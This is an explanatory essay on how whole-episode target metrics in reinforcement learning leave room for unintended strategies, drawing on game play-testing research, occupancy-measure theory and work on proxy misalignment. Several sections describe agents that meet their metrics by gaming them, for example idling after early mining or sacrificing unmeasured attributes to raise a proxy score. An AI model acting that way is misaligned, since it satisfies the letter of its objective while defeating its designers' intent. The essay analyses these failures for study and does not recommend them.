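# Whole-episode target metrics in reinforcement learning: why they admit unintended strategies, and what adding metrics does

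## What whole-episode target metrics are and why they are used

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward usually stands for success, such as winning a game. Sometimes, though, the people training the program want it to finish with particular statistics, such as a set number of shots fired or a set amount of resources gathered. A whole-episode target metric is a statistic of this kind. It summarises a complete run of the task in one number, and training pushes that number towards a value chosen in advance.

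Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022), in *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation*, used such targets to build a program that tests video game levels by playing them as different sorts of people would. They also pointed out as a weakness that many ways of playing, including unintended ones, can produce the same statistics.

### The vocabulary, in one strategy game

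StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two opponents mine resources, construct buildings, raise armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues turned it into a research environment in their 2017 paper *StarCraft II*, and it can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The agent is the program that plays. The state is the situation at one moment, including the terrain, the units and their health, and the stocks of minerals and gas. The agent observes only part of the state, because fog covers the areas where it has no units. An action is one command, such as sending the selected units to a point on the map, and the game offers roughly a hundred million possible commands. The reward is the number the environment returns during play. Vinyals and colleagues used two versions, one that gives +1, 0 or −1 for a win, tie or loss at the end, and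 one based on the game's own running score. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The choice can be random, so π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.

An episode is one complete game. The trajectory τ is everything that happened in it, in order:

τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, a_T, s_T)

Trajectories can be long. In the experiments on the full game, the agent acted about three times a second and an episode could last 30 minutes, so one trajectory could contain about five thousand decisions.

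A summarising function ψ turns a trajectory τ into a short list of M numbers, each of which is a whole-episode metric. For a program that drives, *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2023) suggests average speed, average acceleration and the number of times it brakes. For StarCraft II, the list might include total minerals mined, units lost and game length. The target vector z gives the values the metrics should have when the episode ends. A target is feasible if at least one policy can reach it in the given environment, so a target of mining more minerals than the map contains is infeasible. In this literature, a play-style is a way of playing that a set of such metrics describes, such as a lot of shooting and little healing.

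Summarizing an episode as metrics discards most of the trajectory, and in general nobody can recover it from the numbers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who may take any reasonable route to work and has preferences about the scenery. An observer who knows only how long her trip took can still infer something about those preferences. The paper's methods return a probability distribution over possible explanations, which is appropriate when several routes take equally long.

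### Maximising, aiming and limiting

A designer can use the same metric in training in three ways. If the metric is resources gathered, for example, the designer can ask the agent to gather as much as possible, 5,000 units, or no more than 5,000.

Designers usually have the agent maximise a metric. CollectMineralsAndGas, one of the small practice games that Vinyals and colleagues released, gives the agent a modest base and rewards it for the total resources it collects before time runs out, so collecting more is always better. Where several metrics matter, the designer multiplies each by a reward weight and adds the results: w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + w_Mψ_M. The weights determine how much of a gain in one metric makes up for a loss in another, but they do not fix the final value of any one metric.

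When a metric has a target value, overshooting is an error, just as falling short is. In *UBCL*, Cilan and Özgövde (2025) trained agents for a two-against-two game of collecting and combat. Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe each player's behaviour, including its aggressiveness, cooperativeness and mobility. Before each game, the training procedure draws a random target vector for every player. At each step, the agent earns reward in proportion to how much it has reduced the distance between its current numbers and the target. An attack therefore increases the agent's reward while it is below its aggressiveness target and reduces it once the agent is above.

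A limit only requires the agent to keep a metric on the permitted side of a threshold. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) sets a game character the task of reaching a goal while staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time. Training maximises the expected reward J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C is the expected cost and d is the threshold. If each step on forbidden terrain costs 1 and every other step costs 0, the average cost per step is the share of time spent there, and the threshold is 0.01. An agent that spends 0.5% of its time there already meets the limit, so it gains nothing by being more careful.

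One system can mix these forms. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents from Sony whose style settings act as weights on tyre wear in a racing game, thresholds around opposing cars, or targets for the step length of a simulated walking figure.

Whoever sets a target must also decide whether it applies to every episode or to the average over many. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) use averages in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. They look for policies whose expected totals on several criteria are acceptable, without trying to maximise anything. With an average target of 5,000 units, an agent can meet the target exactly without mining close to 5,000 in any game, for example by mining nothing in half its games and 10,000 units in the other half.

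### Why game developers work with summaries

Researchers use whole-episode target metrics mostly for reasons of money and timing. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and Labory worked at Ubisoft's research lab, and with Corruble they built an agent called CARMI (Configurable Agent with Relative Metrics as Input). It takes a vector of target metrics as input and tries to match them by the end of the episode. They wanted to forecast how hard a new level would be for various kinds of player. Such forecasts are most useful while a game is still in production, when hardly anyone has played it. Their play-test had 30 participants, each playing for about an hour. After they dropped incomplete sessions and an introductory level, and set two levels aside for testing, they had 175 sets of metrics to train on.

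Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues assume that studios will not have full trajectories, although these would hold far more information about each player. Logging every state and action takes bandwidth and computing power, and burdens developers early in production. In their own turn-based game, a single state takes 7,414 numbers to describe, while the play-style takes five. Designers also already care about a few key metrics, and the same logging pipeline is usually used before and after launch. The researchers, who work in the industry, judge that studios "most likely" collect this data already, but they offer no survey.

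Kangasrääsiö and Kaski list further obstacles to recording full paths outside games: blocked or saturated sensors, privacy rules that let an institution release only summaries, and adversaries who hide their moves.

Full records are still possible, and the case for summaries holds only where cost is a real obstacle to keeping them. *Unlocking Open-Player-Modeling-enhanced Game-Based Learning* (2026) describes an architecture for educational games that stores every session in full, including timestamped events and board states, and adds a small reference table so that searches don't have to scan the large logs. A studio that paid for a similar system could compare how an agent reached its numbers with how people reached theirs.

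### What an agent trained only to win leaves out

Some games have no single goal, so developers cannot simply train an agent to win. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019) describes test agents at the publisher Electronic Arts, including one for The Sims Mobile, a game of this kind in which players steer characters through everyday life. The designers wanted to know whether the game's different careers were about equally hard to complete. Zhao and colleagues distinguish skill, meaning how efficiently an agent completes its task, from style, a looser notion of how a player engages with the game. A skilled agent can still play in a way that no human would, for example by relying on reaction times that no human has.

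Where winning is well defined, training for it tends to settle on very few ways to win. The clearest evidence comes from the ice hockey game NHL 26. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against the computer-controlled goalkeeper 20 times, each from a different random starting point, with reward for scoring. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven with a backhand from the right. When the researchers withheld reward for shots that resembled earlier ones, a series of ten runs found both of these shots and eight other good ones. The original 20 runs had therefore shown the designers how the goalkeeper handled only two kinds of shot, although the public would shoot from all over the ice.

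Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues argue that a single overall win rate also hides differences in difficulty, since some players may find a game hard because of how they play it. In their trial, designers relying on an agent trained only to win would have misjudged how much players would use special abilities on new levels.

Skill-driven agents, which play for success, can help rank levels by difficulty for the player population as a whole. *Predicting Game Engagement and Difficulty Using AI Players* (2021), which covers 168 levels of the puzzle game Angry Birds Dream Blast, reports that an agent's best runs can predict human data, such as how many people pass a level, better than its average runs do. Breaking difficulty down by kind of player requires something else, and target metrics are one attempt to provide it.

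### The problem as stated in 2022, and the proposed remedy

In the closing discussion of the CARMI paper, Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues warn that because their metrics cover a whole game, a very long game leaves many ways to reach the same values. They give the example of a real-time strategy game with a metric for resources gathered. The agent could gather the desired amount in some unexpected way, which would give the designers misleading feedback. They do not describe what that way might be, and they had not seen this happen in such a game, since their own test game was turn-based and stopped after ten turns.

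Suppose designers want to know how players who mine about 5,000 minerals will do on a new map, so they give an agent that target. The agent might mine steadily while it builds an army, mine all 5,000 in the first ten minutes and then stand still, or keep a few workers mining in a far corner while the enemy destroys its base. All three strategies meet the target, but their win rates and game lengths would differ widely, and the designers would treat those results as a forecast about real players. Standing still and abandoning the base are unintended strategies, meaning that they meet the stated metrics in ways the designers did not want or foresee.

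Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues had already limited their claims with this in mind. They promise play-styles that are human-like as measured by the metrics, and don't guarantee that the agent's trajectories resemble those of players. In their follow-up, they concede that "few guarantees" exist about overall behaviour, and add that in automated testing the metrics sometimes matter more than the behaviour behind them. This defence is fair as long as designers look only at the target metrics, but in practice they also look at win rates, which were never part of CARMI's target and depend on everything the agent does.

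In 2022, Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues proposed, as a remedy, using more target metrics, and more varied ones, to capture more aspects of play. "The more numerous the number of metrics, the more constrained the agent should be," they write. They also expect more metrics to narrow the gap between the agent's win rates and those of human players. In the mining example, targets for units lost and for minerals mined in the second half of the game would rule out both the idle agent and the one that gives up its base.

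The variety of metrics matters as well as their number. The 2023 follow-up describes a hypothetical self-driving car with ten metrics, nine about speed and one about safety. If all ten count equally, an agent can do well by focusing only on speed, and adding another speed metric would not make the car safer.

Logically, adding a metric can never let in a new behaviour, because any behaviour that exactly meets six targets also meets the first five. The rest of the proposal is a hypothesis that a list of metrics short enough for a designer to write down will exclude the unintended strategies in particular, and that an agent can still learn to meet every target on it. Testing this would require training agents on different numbers of metrics in the same game and comparing them on held-out metrics, which are measured after training and play no part in the reward. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and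 colleagues left the effect of the number of metrics to future work. They trained CARMI on five metrics in 2022 and seven in 2023, but did not vary the number within either paper.

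## Theory: how many behaviours fit the same totals

Extra metrics differ greatly in how many behaviours they rule out. In a game small enough that the behaviours can be counted by hand, one extra metric rules out 97% of the remaining behaviours and another rules out none.

### A ten-turn mining game

Suppose a game lasts ten turns. On each turn the agent can mine, raid a neighbour or idle. Mining and raiding each bring in 10 ore, but raiding also counts as an attack. The game has no randomness, so an episode is a sequence of ten choices, and there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible episodes.

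The designer asks for 50 ore. Mining and raiding each yield 10 ore per turn, so the agent must do one or the other on exactly five of the ten turns. There are C(10,5) = 252 ways to choose those turns and 2⁵ = 32 ways to fill them with mining or raiding, so 252 × 32 = 8,064 sequences meet the target. They range from never attacking anyone to getting all the ore by raiding.

With a target of zero attacks, the agent must mine on every working turn, which leaves 252 sequences. If the designer also wants 30 ore by the end of turn 5, the agent must mine on three of the first five turns (10 ways) and two of the last five (10 ways), so 100 sequences remain. Adding a target of five idle turns removes none of these, because they all have five idle turns already.

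| Targets in force | Sequences left |
|---|---|
| None | 59,049 |
| 50 ore | 8,064 |
| 50 ore, zero attacks | 252 |
| 50 ore, zero attacks, 30 ore by turn 5 | 100 |
| All of these and five idle turns | 100 |

The last target is redundant because an agent that gathers 50 ore in ten turns has to idle on the other five. The ore count also determines ore per turn and the share of turns spent working, so a designer could add a hundred such metrics and still have 100 sequences. A new metric can rule out more sequences only if the existing metrics don't already determine its value.

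Redundancy can be hard to spot because it depends on the game's rules as well as how the designer defines the metrics. If the agent could end the game early, it might mine on five turns, idle on two and stop. A target of five idle turns would rule that out, so the idle-turn metric would no longer be redundant.

The number of sequences that fit also depends on the target's value. With 50 ore, a target of zero attacks leaves 252 sequences, but a target of two attacks leaves 2,520, because the agent can choose which two of its five working turns to spend raiding.

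These counts don't show whether the remaining sequences are the ones the designer wanted. Suppose the designer dislikes long periods of standing still. Of the 252 peaceful sequences, six contain five idle turns in a row. The turn-5 target removes five of the six, including the one in which the agent mines 50 ore straight away and then stops. In the sixth, the agent mines for three turns, stands still for five and mines for two more. The turn-5 target does well here because both it and the problem concern timing, but a training run could still produce the sixth sequence.

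Many more sequences fit the same totals in longer games. In twenty turns, 184,756 sequences meet a target of 100 ore and no attacks, compared with 252 for the equivalent target in ten turns. Going from ten turns to twenty raises the number of possible pairs of ore and attack totals from 66 to 231, while the number of sequences rises from 59,049 to about 3.5 billion. The average pair therefore fits about 900 sequences in the short game and 15 million in the long one. The number of values that a fixed list of totals can take grows far more slowly than the number of ways to reach them, and the warning by Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues about very long games rests on this arithmetic.

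### The occupancy measure

Real games involve chance, agents often choose actions at random, and nobody can list the sequences. So the usual tool is the occupancy measure η(s,a), a table that gives, for each state s and action a, the expected number of times a policy takes a in s during an episode.

Not every table of numbers is possible, since an agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. For every state s′ that does not end the episode, the table must satisfy

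Σₐ η(s′,a) = μ(s′) + Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) η(s,a), with every η(s,a) ≥ 0.

These are the flow equations. The left side is the expected number of departures from s′. On the right, μ(s′) is the probability that the episode starts in s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, so the right side is the expected number of arrivals. Conversely, any table that satisfies the equations is produced by the policy π(a|s) = η(s,a) / Σ_b η(s,b). In states the agent never visits, the policy can be anything.

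The table is useful because expected totals are linear in it. If a metric gains f(s,a) whenever the agent takes action a in state s, then

expected total = Σₛ,ₐ η(s,a) f(s,a).

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) proves this for episodes of fixed length. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so each action contributes its amount times the expected number of times the agent takes it to the expected total. The formula covers any metric that adds up step by step, such as ore or attacks. It also covers ore collected by turn 5 if the state includes the turn number. It covers the longest run of idle turns only if the state also includes the length of the current run and the longest run so far.

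With S reachable non-terminal states and A actions in each, the table has SA entries. The flow equations impose S independent conditions, one for each state, so the set of possible tables has dimension SA − S = S(A−1). A policy has the same number of free probabilities, A−1 in each state, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* with an example that has two states and two actions. The table has four entries, but the possible tables fill only a two-dimensional region. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gets the same count for tasks that never end. One of its balance equations follows from the others, but the rule that the frequencies sum to 1 replaces it.

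The region is a convex polytope, a flat-sided body like a cube or pyramid but usually with many more dimensions. Karwowski and colleagues show that it is the smallest convex shape that contains the tables of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. In the mining game with the turn number as the state, S = 10 and A = 3, so the polytope has 20 dimensions.

### What a target removes

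A target for an average total adds one linear equation to the flow equations, which restricts the polytope to a slice. If the target lies strictly between the lowest and highest values still attainable, the slice has one dimension fewer than the polytope. A redundant target leaves the number of dimensions unchanged. A game with 1,000 states and ten actions has 9,000 dimensions, so five targets within those limits leave at least 8,995.

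In the mining game, requiring an average of 50 ore reduces the dimension from 20 to 19. Also requiring an average of two attacks reduces it to 18, and adding an average of 30 ore by turn 5 reduces it to 17. Adding a fourth requirement, an average of five idle turns, leaves it at 17.

A target of zero raids would have a much larger effect. The number of raids can't be negative, so the average is zero only if the probability of raiding is zero on all ten turns. Adding this one equation to the 50-ore target reduces the dimension from 19 to 9. When a target is at the extreme of its possible range, the behaviours that meet it form a face of the polytope, which can have far fewer dimensions than the whole polytope. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives general descriptions of these faces for tasks that eventually end.

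A target at the maximum works the same way. An agent that averages 100 ore never idles, so its only choice on each turn is between mining and raiding. This leaves 10 dimensions, compared with 19 for an average of 50. Counting individual action sequences, 1,024 total 100 ore and 8,064 total 50. If the designer also requires zero attacks, the only sequence that meets the 100-ore target is mining every turn, while 252 sequences still meet the 50-ore target.

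More generally, a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy achieves the highest expected total. If no other policy ties with it, aiming for that maximum fixes what the agent does in every state it visits. The points that give an intermediate total form a slice through the polytope's interior, so many policies can reach that total by trading more of the metric in one state for less in another. Aiming for the maximum therefore restricts behaviour more, though the designer may hate the behaviour that results.

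Limits usually remove part of the polytope without lowering its dimension. A cap on average ore, for example, lowers the dimension only if it is set at an extreme. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, if some policy can meet all the limits, the remaining tables still form a convex polytope, and so do the combinations of totals the agent can reach. Of the 8,064 sequences with 50 ore, a limit of two attacks leaves 4,032, a limit of five leaves all of them, and a limit of zero leaves 252, the same as an exact target of zero.

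The number of dimensions is a poor measure of danger, however. A difference between two policies counts as a dimension even if it affects only a state that comes up once in a thousand games, or the order of a few harmless actions. The count shows that a short list of targets set between the extremes can't determine behaviour in a large game. Whether the behaviours that meet those targets include any the designer would object to depends on the game.

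### Average totals and single games

Three peaceful agents in the mining game have the same average but differ widely from game to game:

| Agent | Average ore | Standard deviation | Games with exactly 50 ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin before each game, then always mines or always idles | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin on every turn to decide whether to mine | 50 | 15.8 | 24.6% |
| Mines on odd turns in half its games and on even turns in the rest | 50 | 0 | 100% |

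The all-or-nothing agent at the top plays like the one in the earlier 5,000-unit example. All three agents mine with probability one half on every turn, so they have the same occupancy measure when the state is the turn number. Adding more average targets defined on turns and actions therefore cannot distinguish them. Dima and colleagues rely on the general result that for any policy with memory, there is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected totals.

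Choosing a policy at the start of an episode and following it throughout is a standard technique. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to achieve any average that lies between those of policies they already have, and note that with k metrics, a mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies. Adding average targets therefore doesn't stop an agent from meeting them with a mixture of policies, none of which meets them all. Suppose the designer wants no attacks, 50 ore in total and 30 ore by turn 5, all on average. An agent can mine throughout in 40% of games, mine only for the first five turns in 20%, and idle throughout in the other 40%. Its averages match all three targets exactly, but none of its games meets both ore targets.

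Such mixtures are sometimes the only way to get an average right. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example in which runs never end and the best solution leaves the starting state in exactly 20% of them. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this, because any fixed, nonzero chance of leaving at each step makes leaving certain in the long run. Choosing "stay" for 80% of runs and "leave" for the other 20% solves the problem.

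Much of the theory scores an agent on its average over infinitely many episodes, while a user sees only a few. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the two ways of scoring agree when the objective is linear in the occupancy measure. They can differ when it is curved, as *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows for tasks without a fixed end. The squared distance from 50 ore is a curved objective. It is 0 for the all-or-nothing agent's long-run average and 2,500 for any one game. For the average of K games, its expected value is 2,500/K, so the average over 100 games is typically within about 5 ore of the target. A designer who simulated 100 games and looked only at the mean would probably approve this agent.

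Efroni and colleagues describe a related form of cancellation as a learner trains. If its score adds up how far each successive policy is above or below a limit, a cautious policy can make up for an earlier one that broke the limit. A stricter score adds up only the breaches, and Efroni and colleagues prove bounds on it for algorithms that solve a linear program over occupancy measures. For methods that adjust penalty weights during training, which are closer to those used in practice, they could bound only the score that allows cancellation.

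### Asking for the right total in every game

One fix is to make the spread a metric too. The variance of total ore X is E[X²] − (E[X])², so once the average is 50, a variance target is a target for E[X²]. We can write that as a sum over turns only if the state also includes the ore gathered so far, x. Gathering another 10 ore then adds (x + 10)² − x² = 20x + 100 to the square. With this larger state, the mining game has 55 non-terminal states and 110 dimensions, which a target of 50 ore on average reduces to 109.

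A variance target of zero, the lowest possible value, removes far more than one dimension. The agent can no longer work once it has 50 ore, or idle when it needs every remaining turn to reach 50, which leaves 55 dimensions. A looser variance target rules out much less. For example, an agent that tosses a coin every turn has a variance of 250, and so does one that gathers exactly 50 ore in 90% of its games, mines throughout in 5% and idles throughout in 5%.

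A per-episode target requires 50 ore in every game, which is the same as requiring an expected squared miss of zero. This excludes the all-or-nothing agent, but an agent can still use any of the original 8,064 sequences or choose among them at random with any probabilities. CARMI and the UBCL agents work towards their targets within each game, so all-or-nothing play would reduce their reward.

In a game with chance in it, though, an exact per-episode target may be infeasible, and trying to get as close as possible can distort behaviour. Suppose raids are forbidden and each attempt at mining fails one time in ten. The best an agent can do is mine from the first turn until it has 50 ore and then stop, which hits the target in 99.985% of games. Any idle turn before that point leaves it one fewer attempt to reach 50. The per-episode target therefore again produces an agent that gathers its resources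 early and then stands still. An average target creates no such pressure, because the agent can mine at a steady rate and let good and bad luck cancel out across games. Accepting a range around 50 would weaken the pressure, since a few idle turns early on would reduce the chance of success less.

### Choosing among the policies that match

The same ambiguity arises in apprenticeship learning, where a program learns from an expert's demonstrations to perform as well as the expert, without anyone writing down a reward. Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving, which is much easier to demonstrate than to describe with numbers for safe distances and lane changes. The program measures features of each state, such as which lane the car is in, and aims to match the expert's feature expectations. These are the expected totals of those features, with later steps counting for less.

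Their main result shows when the leftover freedom is harmless. Suppose the expert values a weighted sum of the features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. If a policy's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value to the expert is also within ε of the expert's own, so the policy can behave quite differently and still be almost as good. If the features leave out part of what the expert values, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest amount left out in any state. For a game designer, this means that matching ore and attacks preserves only weighted sums of the two, which usually don't include win rate.

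The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and then repeats a loop. It finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy to maximise that reward, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin is small enough. The designer can then pick a policy by hand or let the program mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each episode. Because the choice is made once per episode, the mixture has the same weakness as the all-or-nothing miner.

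In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, a person demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible. The program used 15 features, covering the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. It imitated every style recognisably, though the totals didn't always match closely. In the demonstration of hitting cars, the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the imitation. The researchers chose each final policy by looking at how it behaved.

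Abbeel and Ng also mention the limiting case of adding features, in which every state-action pair has its own feature. Matching all of these means matching the whole occupancy measure. In the mining game that takes 20 independent targets, and the all-or-nothing agent would still meet them. The number of demonstrations needed for their guarantee also grows slightly faster than the number of features.

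Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that many policies, and many mixtures of them, produce the same feature counts, and that Abbeel and Ng offered no way to choose. They proposed taking the most random distribution over paths that still matches the averages. Randomness here means entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which is highest when probability is spread evenly. Where actions have certain results, the solution has the form

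P(τ) ∝ exp(θ₁ψ₁(τ) + … + θ_Mψ_M(τ)),

where ψ₁ to ψ_M are the path's totals and the method tunes the weights θ until the averages match. Two paths with the same totals get the same probability, so the distribution adds no preference that the metrics don't imply.

When the only target is an average of 50 ore, maximum entropy gives a mining agent that idles with probability 1/2 on each turn and mines or raids with probability 1/4 each. Adding a target of zero attacks changes this to mining or idling with probability 1/2 each. The all-or-nothing agent matches the same averages, but maximum entropy excludes it because it puts all its probability on two sequences. The maximum-entropy agent with both targets still plays some games without mining, but on average only one in 1,024.

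This is a sensible default when nothing more is known, but it doesn't make up for anything the designer forgot to specify. With only the ore target, the agent raids 2.5 times per game on average, even if human players almost never raid. The average also depends on how the game divides up its actions. Splitting "raid" into two commands with the same effects, "raid east" and "raid west", raises the average to 3.3, although the target hasn't changed.

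Ziebart and colleagues handled actions with random results by using an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later version of the method that counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what has happened so far.

For their main test, they recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and described each trip by 22 totals, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted the model to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. At least 90% of the distance matched in 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route. The 22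 totals and the entropy rule captured something about how the drivers chose, but nearly half of the predicted routes differed from the real one over more than a tenth of the distance. Some of that error probably comes from fitting one set of weights to 25 different people, so not all of it is evidence that the list of totals was too short.

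## Theory: unmeasured quantities, maximising and aiming for a target

Counting behaviours shows how much freedom a list of metrics leaves an agent, but not how the agent will use it. Much of that depends on the unmeasured quantities. If they compete with the score for time or resources, an agent that maximises the score has a reason to reduce them. An agent that only has to reach a fixed total has less reason to reduce them, though its target doesn't prevent it from doing so.

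### Maximising part of what people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who cares about L attributes of the world but can tell the agent about only J of them, where J < L. A state s lists the level of every attribute. The designer's utility U(s) and a constraint function C(s) both rise with each attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so when C(s) = 0, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent maximises a proxy score that rises with the J named attributes and does not depend on the rest.

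In a game, the shared resource might be turns. If the mining game also let the agent scout, and the designer valued scouting but rewarded only ore, the agent would give up 10 ore for every turn it spent scouting.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the state converges, every attribute the metric omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the metric includes, and score higher.

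That may be harmless if the floor is tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The floor of some unnamed attribute must also be low enough, and how low depends on u. Under these conditions, maximising any continuous proxy that rises with its named attributes eventually takes utility down to u or below, however low u is. The proof uses the same kind of swap. From the state with the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least u, lowering the unnamed attribute makes a still higher score possible, so the highest scores must lie where utility is below u.

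The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. It holds whenever utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, every attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive minimum, and its marginal utility per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, so utility is the sum of their four levels. The squares of those levels can total at most 100. The best state has all four at 5, for a utility of 20. An agent that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. If the levels started at 3, 3, 6 and 6, utility was 18, and the designer would have done better without the agent. In the simulation, utility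 rises at first and then falls, and the designer eventually ends up worse off than at the start whichever two attributes the agent is told to maximise.

### A budget of 12

A smaller example allows a comparison with targets. An agent divides a budget of 12 among three activities in non-negative amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃, and it may leave some unspent. The value to the designer is √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃.

| Instruction to the agent | Resulting split | Value to the designer |
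|---|---|---|
| Maximise √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ | (4, 4, 4) | 6 |
| Maximise x₁ | (12, 0, 0) | 3.46 |
| Maximise √x₁ + √x₂ | (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 |
| Make x₁ equal 4 | 4, and up to 8 on the rest | 2 to 6 |
| Make x₁ and x₂ equal 4 | (4, 4, anything from 0 to 4) | 4 to 6 |

Measuring a second activity helps the maximising agent, but x₃ stays at zero. The floor of zero keeps the loss modest.

The theorems apply only to scores that always rise with the attribute, so they don't cover the targets, where the score drops if the agent overshoots. With x₁ fixed at 4, the agent can achieve the best possible result by splitting the other 8 evenly, but it can also spend none of it and do worse than if it had maximised x₁. A second target raises the worst case from 2 to 4 but still doesn't guarantee the good outcome.

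The result then depends on what else influences the agent. If it picks uniformly at random among the splits that meet the target, the value averages 5.02 with one target and 5.33 with two, so even one target beats maximising two metrics. But if every unit spent incurs a small penalty, perhaps because training favours finishing early, the agent spends only what its targets require, and the value is 2 with one target and 4 with two. If the rules require it to spend the whole budget, the value is at least 4.83 with one target and the full 6 with two.

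The designer also has to choose sensible targets. Targets of 6 for both x₁ and x₂ leave nothing for x₃, the same result the maximising agent reached. CARMI's targets could come from records of human players, but a designer without such records might well set them too high.

Redundant metrics also matter more when the agent maximises. A second copy of x₁ changes nothing as a target, but gives x₁ extra weight in a sum. If the sum has nine copies of √x₁ and one of √x₂, like the hypothetical car with nine speed metrics and one safety metric, the agent puts 11.85 into the first activity and the value falls from 4.90 to 3.83. Adding a metric can never let in a new behaviour when the targets are exact, but it can when the agent maximises a weighted sum.

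### Stopping in time

Suppose the budget starts at (1, 1, 10), which is worth 5.16. An agent rewarded for √x₁ + √x₂ moves units out of the third activity, and the value rises to 6 at (4, 4, 4). The agent then continues to (6, 6, 0), which increases the proxy further but lowers the value to 4.90.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose, as one remedy, letting the designer change the proxy or switch the agent off at regular intervals. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses, which is 1/(2√x) in the budget example. If the designer always rewards the J most sensitive attributes, small steps are guaranteed to improve utility until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes have equal sensitivity, which happens at (4, 4, 4) in the example.

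The guarantee assumes that the designer knows the sensitivities, checks often enough to keep up with the agent's changes, and remains able to intervene. It also assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unnamed attribute only when this frees something a named one needs. Without this last assumption, the agent might wreck an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is to switch the agent off at once.

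Another remedy is to make the agent keep every unnamed attribute at its current level, so that gains in a suitable proxy are also gains in utility. From (1, 1, 10), however, holding the third activity at 10 leaves only 2 for the others, so nothing improves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to make an agent preserve many unlisted attributes. Combining the remedies reaches the best state if utility is concave and cost is convex. The designer repeatedly rewards the most and least sensitive attributes while the agent holds the others fixed.

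A target, which the designer sets before training begins, is a cruder way to make the agent stop in time. With targets of 4 for x₁ and x₂, an efficient agent starting from (1, 1, 10) takes six units from the third activity and stops at the best split, (4, 4, 4). An inefficient agent can meet the same targets and still waste the four units left in the third activity.

### Workers who are paid for part of the job

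Economists studied this problem in people long before it arose in machines. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may sacrifice quality for output or wear out shared machines.

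In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and a reward for one task draws attention away from the others. For example, a building contractor divides attention between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and care and courtesy, which the homeowner can't. The job is worth nothing without some care and courtesy. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would move all the contractor's attention to the schedule.

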